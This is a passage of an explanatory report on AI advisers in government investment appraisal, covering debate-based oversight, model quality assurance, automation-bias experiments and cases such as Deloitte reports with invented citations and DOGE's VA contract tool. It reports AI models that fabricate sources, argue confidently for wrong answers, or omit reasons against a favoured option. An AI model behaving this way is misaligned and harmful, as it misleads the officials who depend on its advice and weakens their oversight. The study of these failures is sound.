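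An argument can be sound even if it isn't what produced the answer. If the stated reason for the stations is that they will relieve dangerous crowding, engineers can measure the crowding, whatever else influenced the model. But checking the stated reasons won't reveal the ones left out. A model biased towards railways could give five true reasons for the stations and omit two better reasons against them.

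Officials can test a stated reason by removing it. If the adviser says that passenger growth justifies the stations, they can set growth to zero and run the case again. If the recommendation stays the same, growth wasn't essential to it, and they should find out what was. They need to run the test several times, because a single changed answer could be due to chance.

### Setting two models against each other

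Another proposal is to have one model argue for a project and another against it, so that each exposes the other's mistakes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about short stories. Two models that had the story argued for opposite answers and could quote from the text. The judge saw only their arguments and quotations. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Debate raised the accuracy of weaker language models acting as judges from 48% to 76%.

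An official who hasn't read a 300-page business case is in much the same position as those judges. If one model claims that the contractor's price includes the lifts, the other can quote the page that excludes them. Debate could therefore help a busy official find facts in long documents.

The value of debate is less clear when the judge can read everything the debaters can. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single model randomly assigned to argue for a right or wrong answer. They also did better with debate than on their own when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but on other tasks the results of that comparison were mixed.

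Passenger numbers for 2050 can't be looked up, so neither debater can settle the forecast by quoting a document. If both debaters overlook the same error, neither will point it out. For example, two models could debate the stations' passenger numbers at length and both miss that the cost is in the wrong year's prices.

### The West Coast rail franchise

Britain's Department for Transport made that mistake with prices in 2012, using an ordinary financial model. In August, it announced that it intended to let First Group run the InterCity West Coast trains between London and Glasgow, a business with revenue of £720m in 2009-10. It cancelled the decision in October, after officials found the errors while preparing to defend themselves in court against Virgin, a rival bidder.

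The department wanted protection in case the winner went bust, so it could require a bidder's parent company to promise a loan. Officials worked out the size of the loan using a model with 500 economic scenarios, which colleagues had built for internal discussions about how the operator's payments should vary with the national economy. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, reported in *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) that nobody did extra checks on the model when its purpose changed.

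The model gave its results in 2010 prices, but officials read them as cash amounts for later years, when prices would be higher. The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) found that this made the loan figures nearly 50% too low. The model also assumed that a 1% change in GDP would change revenue by roughly 1.4%, while the guidance for bidders used 1.8%. At 1.8%, some loans would have had to be two to three times as large. The department wanted loans large enough that the operator would fail in no more than 4.4% of scenarios, but tests using the 1.8% figure suggested a failure rate of about 30% with the loans it requested.

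An official with no knowledge of economic modelling could have caught the price error by asking which year's prices the results used. Interviews suggested that someone had reviewed the model internally, but the inquiry found no record of an audit.

Better checks on the model alone wouldn't have saved the competition. The committee that set the loans departed from the department's published method and relied partly on its own view of the right amount. The minister then received an inaccurate account of how the committee had set them. The National Audit Office also found that managers were too reassured by narrow outside reviews, in which the reviewers often depended on the department to tell them what was wrong. An AI adviser could create the same weakness if reviewers read only its summary of its own work.

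By December 2012 the affair had cost an estimated £8.9m in staff and advisers. The errors were discovered because a rival bidder had the money and the motive to sue. Most investment decisions have no such opponent, so a similar mistake in the station programme could go unnoticed until the money ran out.

### What the rules for ordinary models would require of AI

The cancellation led to HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013), known as the Macpherson Review after Nicholas Macpherson, the senior Treasury official who led it. It found hundreds of models influencing government policy and recommended that each important one have a single senior owner. Advice to ministers that relied on such a model should summarise the checks on it, and the owner should confirm that users understood its limits. The review also called for analysts to be able to say no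 when someone relied on a result more than was justified.

The AQuA Book turned these ideas into working guidance, and its 2025 edition covers AI. It treats most AI systems as "black boxes", models whose inner workings people can't see or easily understand. The UK government's *Quality assuring analysis* says the book's checks apply to anything that turns an input into an output, from machine learning models to sums on the back of a napkin. They therefore apply when an analyst pastes a language model's cost estimate into an appraisal, even if the estimate came from a quick question to a chatbot.

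The National Audit Office's *Framework to review models* (2016) matches the amount of checking to a model's complexity and the risk of the decision, from basic testing by the developer up to an external audit. An AI adviser on a billion-pound programme would rank near the top on both.

The guidance requires the assurer, who formally checks the work, to be independent of the analyst who produced it. Having two people isn't enough if both ask the same language model. The assurer needs a separate source of evidence, such as a reference class of similar past projects, an engineer or a calculation built from scratch.

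The AQuA Book also says that reusing a model may require fresh checks that its method, assumptions and data suit the new purpose. The West Coast case lacked this safeguard. Such checks are especially demanding for language models because people use them for almost everything. A ministry that has tested a language model on summarising consultation responses has learned very little about how well it forecasts costs. The ministry would need a separate test for each important use, and the model's owner would have to know all of those uses.

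Version control is also harder, because a department can keep an old spreadsheet for decades, but a vendor may update or withdraw a language model within months. The ministry should therefore require a fixed version in its contract and repeat its tests after every change. It should also save the instructions, documents and full outputs behind each recommendation, because an auditor ten years later may be unable to run the model again.

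For black boxes, the guidance places more weight on experts who can judge whether the outputs make sense. A ministry that used an AI adviser to manage with fewer engineers and economists would lose the people best able to notice that a tunnel's estimated cost is half what it should be.

British departments should publish a list of their most important models at least once a year. They may leave a model out for reasons such as commercial interests or because a policy is still being developed. Both reasons could apply to a private company's AI system advising on an undecided investment, so the public might not learn about the system until after the decision.

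Before a decision, an approver has to review the evidence from these checks and be confident that the analysis is good enough. For the stations, that evidence could include the switching values, the repeated runs, the back-test and the share of planted errors that reviewers caught. Gathering it may take weeks, while an AI adviser can write the whole appraisal overnight. Under the AQuA Book, a department that runs out of time should acknowledge this in a written statement of the analysis's known limitations. A minister who reads that statement can still wait for the remaining checks.

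## Do officials defer too readily to machine advice?

Checks on an AI adviser are useful only if officials reject advice that fails them. In some experiments, people who consulted a chatbot followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. In others, people overruled an algorithm nearly 90% of the time. The difference probably has more to do with how easily people could see that something was wrong than with how they feel about machines.

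### Following too much, too little or selectively

Over-reliance means following wrong advice when the available evidence should have led the official to reject it. If the AI adviser assumes that 100 million passengers a year use the stations but the ticket gates count 60 million, a minister who accepts the adviser's figure is over-relying on it. Under-reliance means rejecting sound advice, perhaps because the adviser once made a mistake about a bridge. Selective adherence means following advice only when it suits what one already believes. A minister who likes railways might accept a favourable report on the stations and dismiss an equally careful report against a new line.

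*Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides over-reliance into errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. Omissions are harder to notice in an appraisal because there is no wrong sentence to object to. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also stress that over-reliance is a behaviour rather than a feeling. A minister who distrusts AI but signs off on its advice for lack of time is still over-relying on it.

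Automation bias is narrower than excessive deference. It means following advice despite contrary evidence because a machine gave the advice. To detect it, researchers have to compare how people respond to the same advice from a machine and from a person. Many experiments lack this comparison, so they can't show whether people would have trusted a human consultant just as much.

### How review can hurt or help

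Suppose an AI adviser recommends 100 projects for approval, and 90 of the recommendations are sound. A ministry that follows them all makes 90 correct decisions. If it adds a reviewer who rejects three of the ten unsound recommendations and five of the 90 sound ones, the ministry correctly approves 85 projects and correctly rejects three. That makes 88 correct decisions, two fewer than without the reviewer.

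But some mistakes cost more than others. If approving a bad project costs five times as much as missing a good one, then

Loss without review = 10 × 5 = 50

Loss with review = 7 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 40

The review is worthwhile if approving a bad project costs more than about 1.7 times as much as missing a good one. That is plausible for a billion-pound scheme that nobody can undo, though missing a good flood defence could cost more than building a mediocre road.

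This reviewer helps because they reject 30% of the unsound recommendations and only 6% of the sound ones. Someone who rejected eight recommendations at random would stop, on average, 0.8 bad projects and 7.2 good ones, and the loss would rise to about 53. So a sceptical reviewer also needs to be able to tell unsound recommendations from sound ones.

The same reviewer can also do more harm than good as the adviser improves. If only two of the 100 recommendations are unsound, the loss without review is 10. Review with the same rejection rates raises it to about 12, because the reviewer now has few bad projects to catch but still rejects some good ones by mistake.

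### Officials who overruled the algorithm

Three Dutch experiments compared advice attributed to an algorithm with advice attributed to human experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked participants to act as board members of a school that had to let go of one of three new teachers. Each teacher had a written evaluation from the personnel department and a predicted performance score from 1 to 10. Some participants were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, others that consultants had, and all were told that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to trust the scores or the evaluations.

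| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

None of the experiments found automation bias. The small differences in the first two could easily be due to chance, and the civil servants followed the algorithm less often than the consultants.

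The March 2020 experiment found selective adherence. When the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan-sounding surname, 12.3% of participants of Dutch descent followed the score, compared with 8.6% when she had a typical Dutch surname. It made no significant difference whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants. The evidence for selective adherence is fairly weak, because the surname effect was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction.

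The civil servants did the opposite, following the score 5.0% of the time for the Moroccan-sounding name and 8.3% for the Dutch one. Only members of the public showed selective adherence, though summaries of this work sometimes attribute it to officials. The Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal weeks before the third experiment. Its tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to both discrimination and faulty algorithms. Civil servants who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms were not significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants. Some participants may also have given the answer they thought would look best.

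These results are encouraging, but the participants had an unusually easy task. The evidence against the score was in the same small table as the score. In a real appraisal it might be in an annex, or nobody might have collected it. The algorithm also gave only a number, whereas a language model can supply persuasive paragraphs.

Other research on professionals has also found little blind deference. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed front-line officials about their use of algorithmic tools. They most often combined the tool with their own judgement, next most often ignored it, and rarely just deferred to it. The EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany largely ignored an AI system's advice when making hiring or lending decisions in an experiment. The EU Policy Lab (2025) added that they were as likely to follow a system that discriminated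 as one designed to be fair. Reviewers who treat good and bad advice alike do no better than the reviewer who rejected eight projects at random.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) cites a 2015 psychology study which found that people often stop using an algorithm after they see it make a mistake, and a 2019 study which found that people frequently prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's in structured tasks. A ministry could therefore go from trusting an adviser too much to trusting it too little after one public failure, even if the adviser is still more accurate than the analysts who replace it.

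### Persuasive wrong answers

Newer experiments test advice from chatbots, and their results are more worrying. Across three experiments, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people seven reasoning puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the first experiment, some of the 359 participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and to argue confidently for the wrong answer to others.

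Participants without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. They consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles and followed 80% of the wrong answers it gave them. Although about half of its answers were wrong, people with access to it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, against 65 for those without.

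Participants clearly over-relied on the chatbot, since they could have found the right answers by thinking harder. This isn't necessarily automation bias, because no group received the same wrong answers from a person. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, but its age matters less than usual because the researchers chose the chatbot's mistakes.

Experts can also defer too readily to machine advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

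Doctors who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. Consulting the chatbot was voluntary, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The doctors' 20 hours of training was not enough to prevent the drop in scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the training helped.

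*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much lower rate in a pathology experiment. Medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI system's estimate. The relevant question was whether the share was above 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts changed their answer to agree with the AI, correcting a mistake 29 times and abandoning a correct answer 38 times. The 38 harmful changes make up 7% of all assessments. This can't be compared directly with the 80% in the puzzle experiment, because the 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert.

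A field experiment in the public sector suggests that the effect of using AI also depends on the task. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) found that AI improved the quality of staff's work on documents by 17% but reduced the quality of their work on data by 12%. Over-reliance is one possible reason for the decline. An investment appraisal involves both kinds of work, so a team using AI could produce a better-written business case based on a worse analysis.

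### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution.

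When people were better than the AI at a task, combining the two beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a tunnel engineer who adjusts an AI's cost estimate for a tunnel may improve it, while a generalist may make it worse.

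Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their work in *AutoAnalysis* to cover experiments with generative AI, which produces text and images. They had AI agents search for studies and extract the results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, this time by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from the much smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone.

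This doesn't mean governments should remove the reviewer whenever the AI is more accurate. The analysis compares average performance, and its scores generally don't give extra weight to rare, expensive mistakes. In the example of 100 recommendations, the reviewer lowered the number of correct decisions but still reduced the loss by a fifth.

### What reduces over-reliance

In the puzzle experiments, the most effective measure was to pay people for correct answers and tell them immediately whether they were right. In Shaw and Nave's test of this with 450 people, the payment was 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, those who received payment and feedback rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. The paid group also rejected fewer of its correct answers. Applying these rates to the example of 100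 recommendations gives the following results.

| Reviewer | Unsound recommendations rejected (of 10) | Sound recommendations rejected (of 90) | Correct decisions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 90 | 50 |
| No payment or feedback | 2.0 | 11.2 | 81 | 51 |
| Payment and feedback | 4.2 | 7.0 | 87 | 36 |

Having a reviewer who behaved like the unpaid participants would be slightly worse than having none. Even the paid participants followed wrong advice more than half the time. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

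Warnings can help if they concern the particular case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a green, amber or red light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

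The lights were based on the average rating from three other language models. An error that researchers planted in one model's advice may be relatively easy for these models to detect, but the lights would work less well for errors that all the models share.

Explanations of AI advice have a mixed record. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from giving people explanations or the AI's level of confidence, while the 2026 update found that explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. Over-reliance was lower when sources were cited or when the wrong explanations contained visible contradictions. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another experiment in which biased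 AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove that harm.

*Trusting the Tool* offers a way to reconcile these findings. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. If the AI adviser cites the page that gives the number of station passengers, an official can check the figure in a minute. Three paragraphs on why passenger numbers will double are no easier to check than the forecast itself, and may only make it more convincing.

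*Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that asking people to decide before they see the advice also reduces over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate it, since the pathologists had recorded their own estimates and still abandoned 38 correct answers. Forming a real prior judgement about an investment also takes work. A director who writes down "probably yes" before opening the adviser's report has little to compare it with. A rough cost estimate based on similar projects would be more useful, because the director would then have to explain any large departure from it.

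Dividing the work between people and AI may be better than having people check all of the AI's work. In the 2026 update, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this correlation may have other causes. A ministry could have the AI adviser collect past costs and do the discounting, while engineers judge the ground conditions.

### From one official to a ministry

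Officials usually have less time to review advice than laboratory participants have to solve a puzzle. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review of research on pilots, doctors and soldiers, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. AI could add to that load even as it saves time. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of workers in several countries, warns that rising expectations may absorb productivity gains. If a team with 600 hours a month goes from reviewing 10 business cases to 30, it has 20 hours for each instead of 60.

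Deadlines may make people worse at correcting bad advice without making them follow it more often. When Shaw and Nave gave people 30 seconds per puzzle, those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often as people without a time limit. But people who rejected a wrong answer under time pressure were much less likely to find the right one. Time pressure didn't change how often the pathologists abandoned correct answers either, though it seemed to make their errors larger. A rushed official might notice that the AI adviser's cost estimate is wrong but replace it with another wrong one.

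Officials also face pressure from ministers to use AI. David Black told Civil Service World, in *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, that many British ministers call AI the future and want officials to get on with using it, but have not thought through what that means in practice.

For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and specialists in or around the British public sector in summer 2025. Several worried that public servants trusted AI output without thinking about it. One described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the content was completely different from the original. If she hadn't read the summary, the client might not have received the right care plan.

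The interviewees also described a "liability mismatch", in which the people formally responsible for overseeing AI lacked the authority or the ability to do so. Some said cautious institutions were slow to provide approved tools, so staff used public chatbots in secret. Secret use would be a particular problem in an investment appraisal, because a reviewer who doesn't know a forecast came from a chatbot will treat it as a colleague's considered estimate. Lyu and colleagues mostly heard about local government and services for children with special educational needs, so their interviews show how these problems arise but not how common they are in investment departments.

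The OECD's *Future directions for BPA* (behavioural public administration) reports that Britain's Cabinet Office tested safeguards on an AI tool used by more than 200 government teams and found that risks such as blindly following the tool's advice were common but preventable. The OECD gives no rates, so we can't tell how much the safeguards helped.

### The safety of having followed the system

An official may follow advice they don't believe because it is safer for their career. Suppose an official thinks the station programme has a 60% chance of failing. Blocking it would annoy the minister, which we can count as one unit of trouble. If the official approves it on their own judgement and it fails, the blame counts as three units. The expected trouble from approving is then 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 units, so the official blocks it. But if an approved AI system recommended the stations, failure might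 bring the official only one unit of trouble, because they followed the procedure. The expected trouble from approving is then 0.6 units, so the official approves the programme while still thinking it will probably fail.

Fear of blame should give officials an even stronger motive to defer when the adviser recommends rejection. If an official overrules the adviser and the project fails, the official has nobody to share the blame with. Following the advice carries little risk, because the government never builds the project and nobody learns how good it would have been. This fear could therefore lead to too many rejections as well as too many approvals.

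There may be a psychological effect as well as a calculated one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite the theory that automated advice acts as a "moral buffer", which makes people feel less responsible because the machine seems to be in charge. None of the experiments described here varied who would take the blame, so they can't show how strong either effect is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), however, concludes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and software design.

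### Losing the skill to disagree

An official willing to reject bad advice still has to recognise it. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish narrow losses of skill, such as slower mental arithmetic in people who use calculators, from broad ones that affect reasoning, writing and judgement. Narrow losses do little harm because calculators are reliable and arithmetic is a limited skill. But a person whose general judgement has weakened is also worse at noticing when the AI is wrong.

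Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study of doctors who used AI during endoscopies. It found that repeatedly deferring to AI can make doctors worse at diagnosis without it. Shorey's *AI and Government Workers* (2025) reports that AI tools can erode institutional knowledge and add to the administrative burden on government staff.

A small loss of skill can cancel the benefit of review. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example gradually gets out of practice and catches only one of the ten unsound recommendations instead of three, while still rejecting five sound ones. The loss is then 9 × 5 + 5 = 50, the same as with no review. The ministry might not notice, because the reviewer still rejects six recommendations and so appears independent.

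To prevent this, a ministry could have its analysts appraise some projects without AI. This would cost more per project, but new analysts would learn to build a cost model, and the ministry would have independent estimates to compare with the adviser's.

### How much applies to a board deciding on a dam?

Directors may be less prone to automation bias than the people who solved puzzles with a chatbot. A board considering a dam may have months to decide, engineers to consult and its reputation at stake, whereas most participants in these experiments had a few minutes and little to lose. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that found the bias in similar conditions found much weaker evidence of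 it.

But the directors' task is also harder. Anyone could check the chatbot's answer to a puzzle by thinking about it, and the teachers' written evaluations were next to their scores. No director can look up how much water a river will carry in 40 years. The diagnostic trials are closer to a board's situation because the doctors needed expert knowledge to notice the errors. But even those trials used cases with answers that experts could score.

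These experiments give good reason to expect that a board will sometimes follow bad advice, particularly when the advice is fluent and the contrary evidence is hard to find. But the 80% from the puzzles and the 7% from pathology both depend on the task, so neither is an estimate of how often a board would approve a bad dam.

Quick feedback was the best remedy in the puzzle experiments, but it is also the hardest to apply to a dam. Participants learned within seconds whether they were right, while directors may wait more than a decade to find out and may have left by then. Planting errors in the advice is a partial substitute, because directors can learn the same day which ones they missed.

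A board also decides as a group, and how much that helps can depend on whether its members examine the evidence independently. Suppose each of nine directors has a 20% chance of noticing a fatal flaw in the adviser's case for the dam. If they examine the evidence independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one will notice it. If all nine read only the adviser's summary, and the summary omits the information that would reveal the flaw, having more directors does not make them more likely to find it.

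## How does AI advice lead a government into a bad investment?

No public record clearly links a failed railway, dam or power line to AI advice. Governments have taken such advice for only a few years, and large projects take longer to fail. The best evidence comes from older computer models and from AI-assisted work on staffing, welfare and contracts. An adviser's flattery or hidden objective can slant its recommendations, but the cases below went wrong for more ordinary reasons.

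### A target that leaves out what matters

An adviser given the wrong objective can do exactly what officials asked and still recommend a bad investment. The classic example is New York's closure of fire stations in the 1970s, which relied on mathematical models rather than AI.

From 1968, New York's fire department worked with the New York City-Rand Institute, a research body, to cope with a rapid rise in demand. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* reports that in November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and permanently moved seven others. In areas with many fires, the city also began sending fewer companies at first to alarms that seemed less serious.

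The changes rested partly on a model of how long fire companies take to reach a fire. According to RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974), its inputs were a region's area, the number of companies there, the rate of alarms and the time that companies spend on each one. In a simplified version, the average distance to a fire is proportional to

√(area ÷ number of free companies)

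Suppose a district has six fire companies and three alarms an hour, and each alarm occupies one company for half an hour. On average, 1.5 companies are busy and 4.5 are free. Closing one company raises the average travel distance by 13%. If alarms then double, an average of only two of the remaining five companies are free, and the distance is 50% greater than at the start, compared with 22% greater if all six companies had stayed open.

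Even with a perfect forecast of travel times, the city would not have known how many lives or buildings would be lost because of a closure. Those losses also depend on how much harm a minute's delay does, which varies with the building and the people in it. The modellers knew that travel time was only a proxy. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) discussed using internal performance measures as proxies for wider results, and how to handle deaths and other rare but important events.

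Research on the link between response distance and fire damage appeared more than four years after the 1972 closures. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) used data on 115,000 building fires from 1968 to 1970. It estimated that when fire companies set out, only 3% to 7% of fires had already destroyed more than 15% of a building's contents, so in most fires there was still a lot to save.

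Fires then devastated the South Bronx. One neighbourhood had 836 buildings in 1970 and nine in 1980, according to New Politics' *The Fires Next Time*. Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, blame the fires largely on the cuts that the institute recommended. Segregation by Design's *The Bronx* adds that the models did not account for the river between Harlem and the South Bronx when estimating travel times. It also counts 13 recommended closures in the Bronx alone, which doesn't match the six citywide closures of 1972 unless the count includes later rounds.

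Others reject this history. In *Instances of Errors, Misrepresentations, Speculation and Analytic Deficiencies*, Wolfe calls the factual claims in Joe Flood's book *The Fires* false or misleading and its analysis fundamentally flawed. Flood's book blames the fire chief's deliberate decisions about where to put firefighters. Many operations researchers still count New York's emergency-service models among their field's successes.

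The defenders are right that demand was already soaring before the closures, so the closures can't explain the whole rise, and that six companies were only 1.6% of the total. But a fire company mainly protects its own district, where its loss matters much more. The closures could well have made the fires worse, but these sources don't establish by how much.

A human adviser could easily have made the same mistake, since people chose travel time as the measure. A firefighter from the Bronx, though, would have known about the river. An AI adviser might have that information too, but its advice would still depend on the objective it was given. If a minister asked it to save passengers the most time per pound spent, it might recommend wider stairs for the stations and leave out the lifts, because few passengers need them.

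### Facts that do not exist

A language model can invent a source, complete with an author, a publisher and page numbers. In July 2025 the Australian government published a 237-page review by the consulting firm Deloitte of the computer systems that apply automatic penalties to welfare recipients. The review cost A$440,000, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher, found up to 20 errors in it, including an invented quotation from a judge and a non-existent book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor.

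In a letter to Australia's Department of Finance, Deloitte said its staff had used AI tools for two publishing tasks at the end of the project: shortening a summary of a court case, and completing and formatting citations. Completing a citation means supplying whatever is missing, and a model that doesn't have the information may make it up. Deloitte said that its staff had been trained to check AI output and that their review had corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, in a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that appropriate review and oversight had not taken place.

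The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code. Its deputy secretary complained that Deloitte had never told the department that AI had caused the citation errors, and asked for the final instalment back. Deloitte sent a corrected report in September and insisted that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. The department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that a further corrected report replaced that version in February 2026.

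If removing the invented sources changed none of the findings, the findings must have rested on something else. That is reassuring, but the invented footnotes are still a problem because readers take footnotes as a sign that someone has read the research. Rudge thought his colleagues' work had been cited as "tokens of legitimacy" without being read.

A second Deloitte report, for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, comes closer to an investment appraisal. CTV News reported that the 526-page Health Human Resources Plan cost nearly C$1.6m and was meant to guide ten years of hiring in the health system. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* found at least four citations of research that does not exist or does not appear to exist.

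Two of these citations supported the claims that incentives for existing staff cost less in the long run than recruiting and training new staff, and that local recruitment is usually the most cost-effective strategy. Martha MacLeod, a supposed co-author of the study cited for the first claim, said her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis and never had the financial data for one.

Global News' *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations* says the firm admitted the citations were wrong. But Deloitte Canada "firmly stands behind" its recommendations, according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. The recommendations may be sound, since hiring locally avoids relocation costs. But the province can't use non-existent studies to work out how much it would save, and it needs that number to choose between local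 and overseas recruitment.

Deloitte Australia's in-house tool ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are now old models. Newer ones know far more, but some still guess often when they don't know. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives "hallucination rates" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. This does not mean that more than half of their answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as

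wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Suppose a model answers 65 of 100 questions correctly. If it answers 59% of the other 35 wrongly instead of declining to answer, it gives about 21 wrong answers. At 4%, the rate Gemini 4 Argon achieved in autumn 2026, it would give one or two.

The model that answers the most questions correctly may not be the safest adviser. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly, more than any other model in that autumn ranking. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% right and only about 5% wrong. A ministry that can look up missing facts might prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, because false answers are hard to spot when a model states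 them confidently.

These questions test factual recall. An adviser with the right documents should do better, but it can still make mistakes. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test on real spreadsheets and reports. One task is to calculate how much California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts and got each of the others wrong at least once.

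Human consultants and officials also get figures wrong, as officials did when they misread the prices in the West Coast rail competition. But they rarely invent a book and attribute it to a colleague, because doing so takes effort and could end a career. People were still at fault at Deloitte, where they put the firm's name on both reports without opening every source.

### A fast answer without the context

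In February 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans, had about 76,000 contracts. Spending an hour on each would have taken about 475 people working full-time for a month.

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), then under Elon Musk, gave the job to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government. ProPublica reported that Lavingia finished the first version of an AI tool on his second day. The tool used older OpenAI models to label contracts "munchable" if the VA could supposedly do without them.

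ProPublica also obtained the tool's instructions. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. The instructions were to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but they didn't explain what other services a hospital needs to provide that care. They also included a check on whether prices were reasonable, but no prices to compare them with.

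The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. They included contracts for internet connections, which the model described as "multiple layers removed" from patient care, and one for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. The model failed to extract any details from the lift contract but still labelled it "munchable" because it found no evidence of clinical support.

It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34m each, or about $37bn in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. So many identical figures should have made anyone suspicious, and the correct values were available in a public database.

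ProPublica found that when DOGE staff revised the tool's instructions, every clarification based on a past mistake dealt with contracts the tool had failed to flag. A ministry that corrected an AI adviser only for rejecting projects the minister liked would gradually build an adviser that approved too much.

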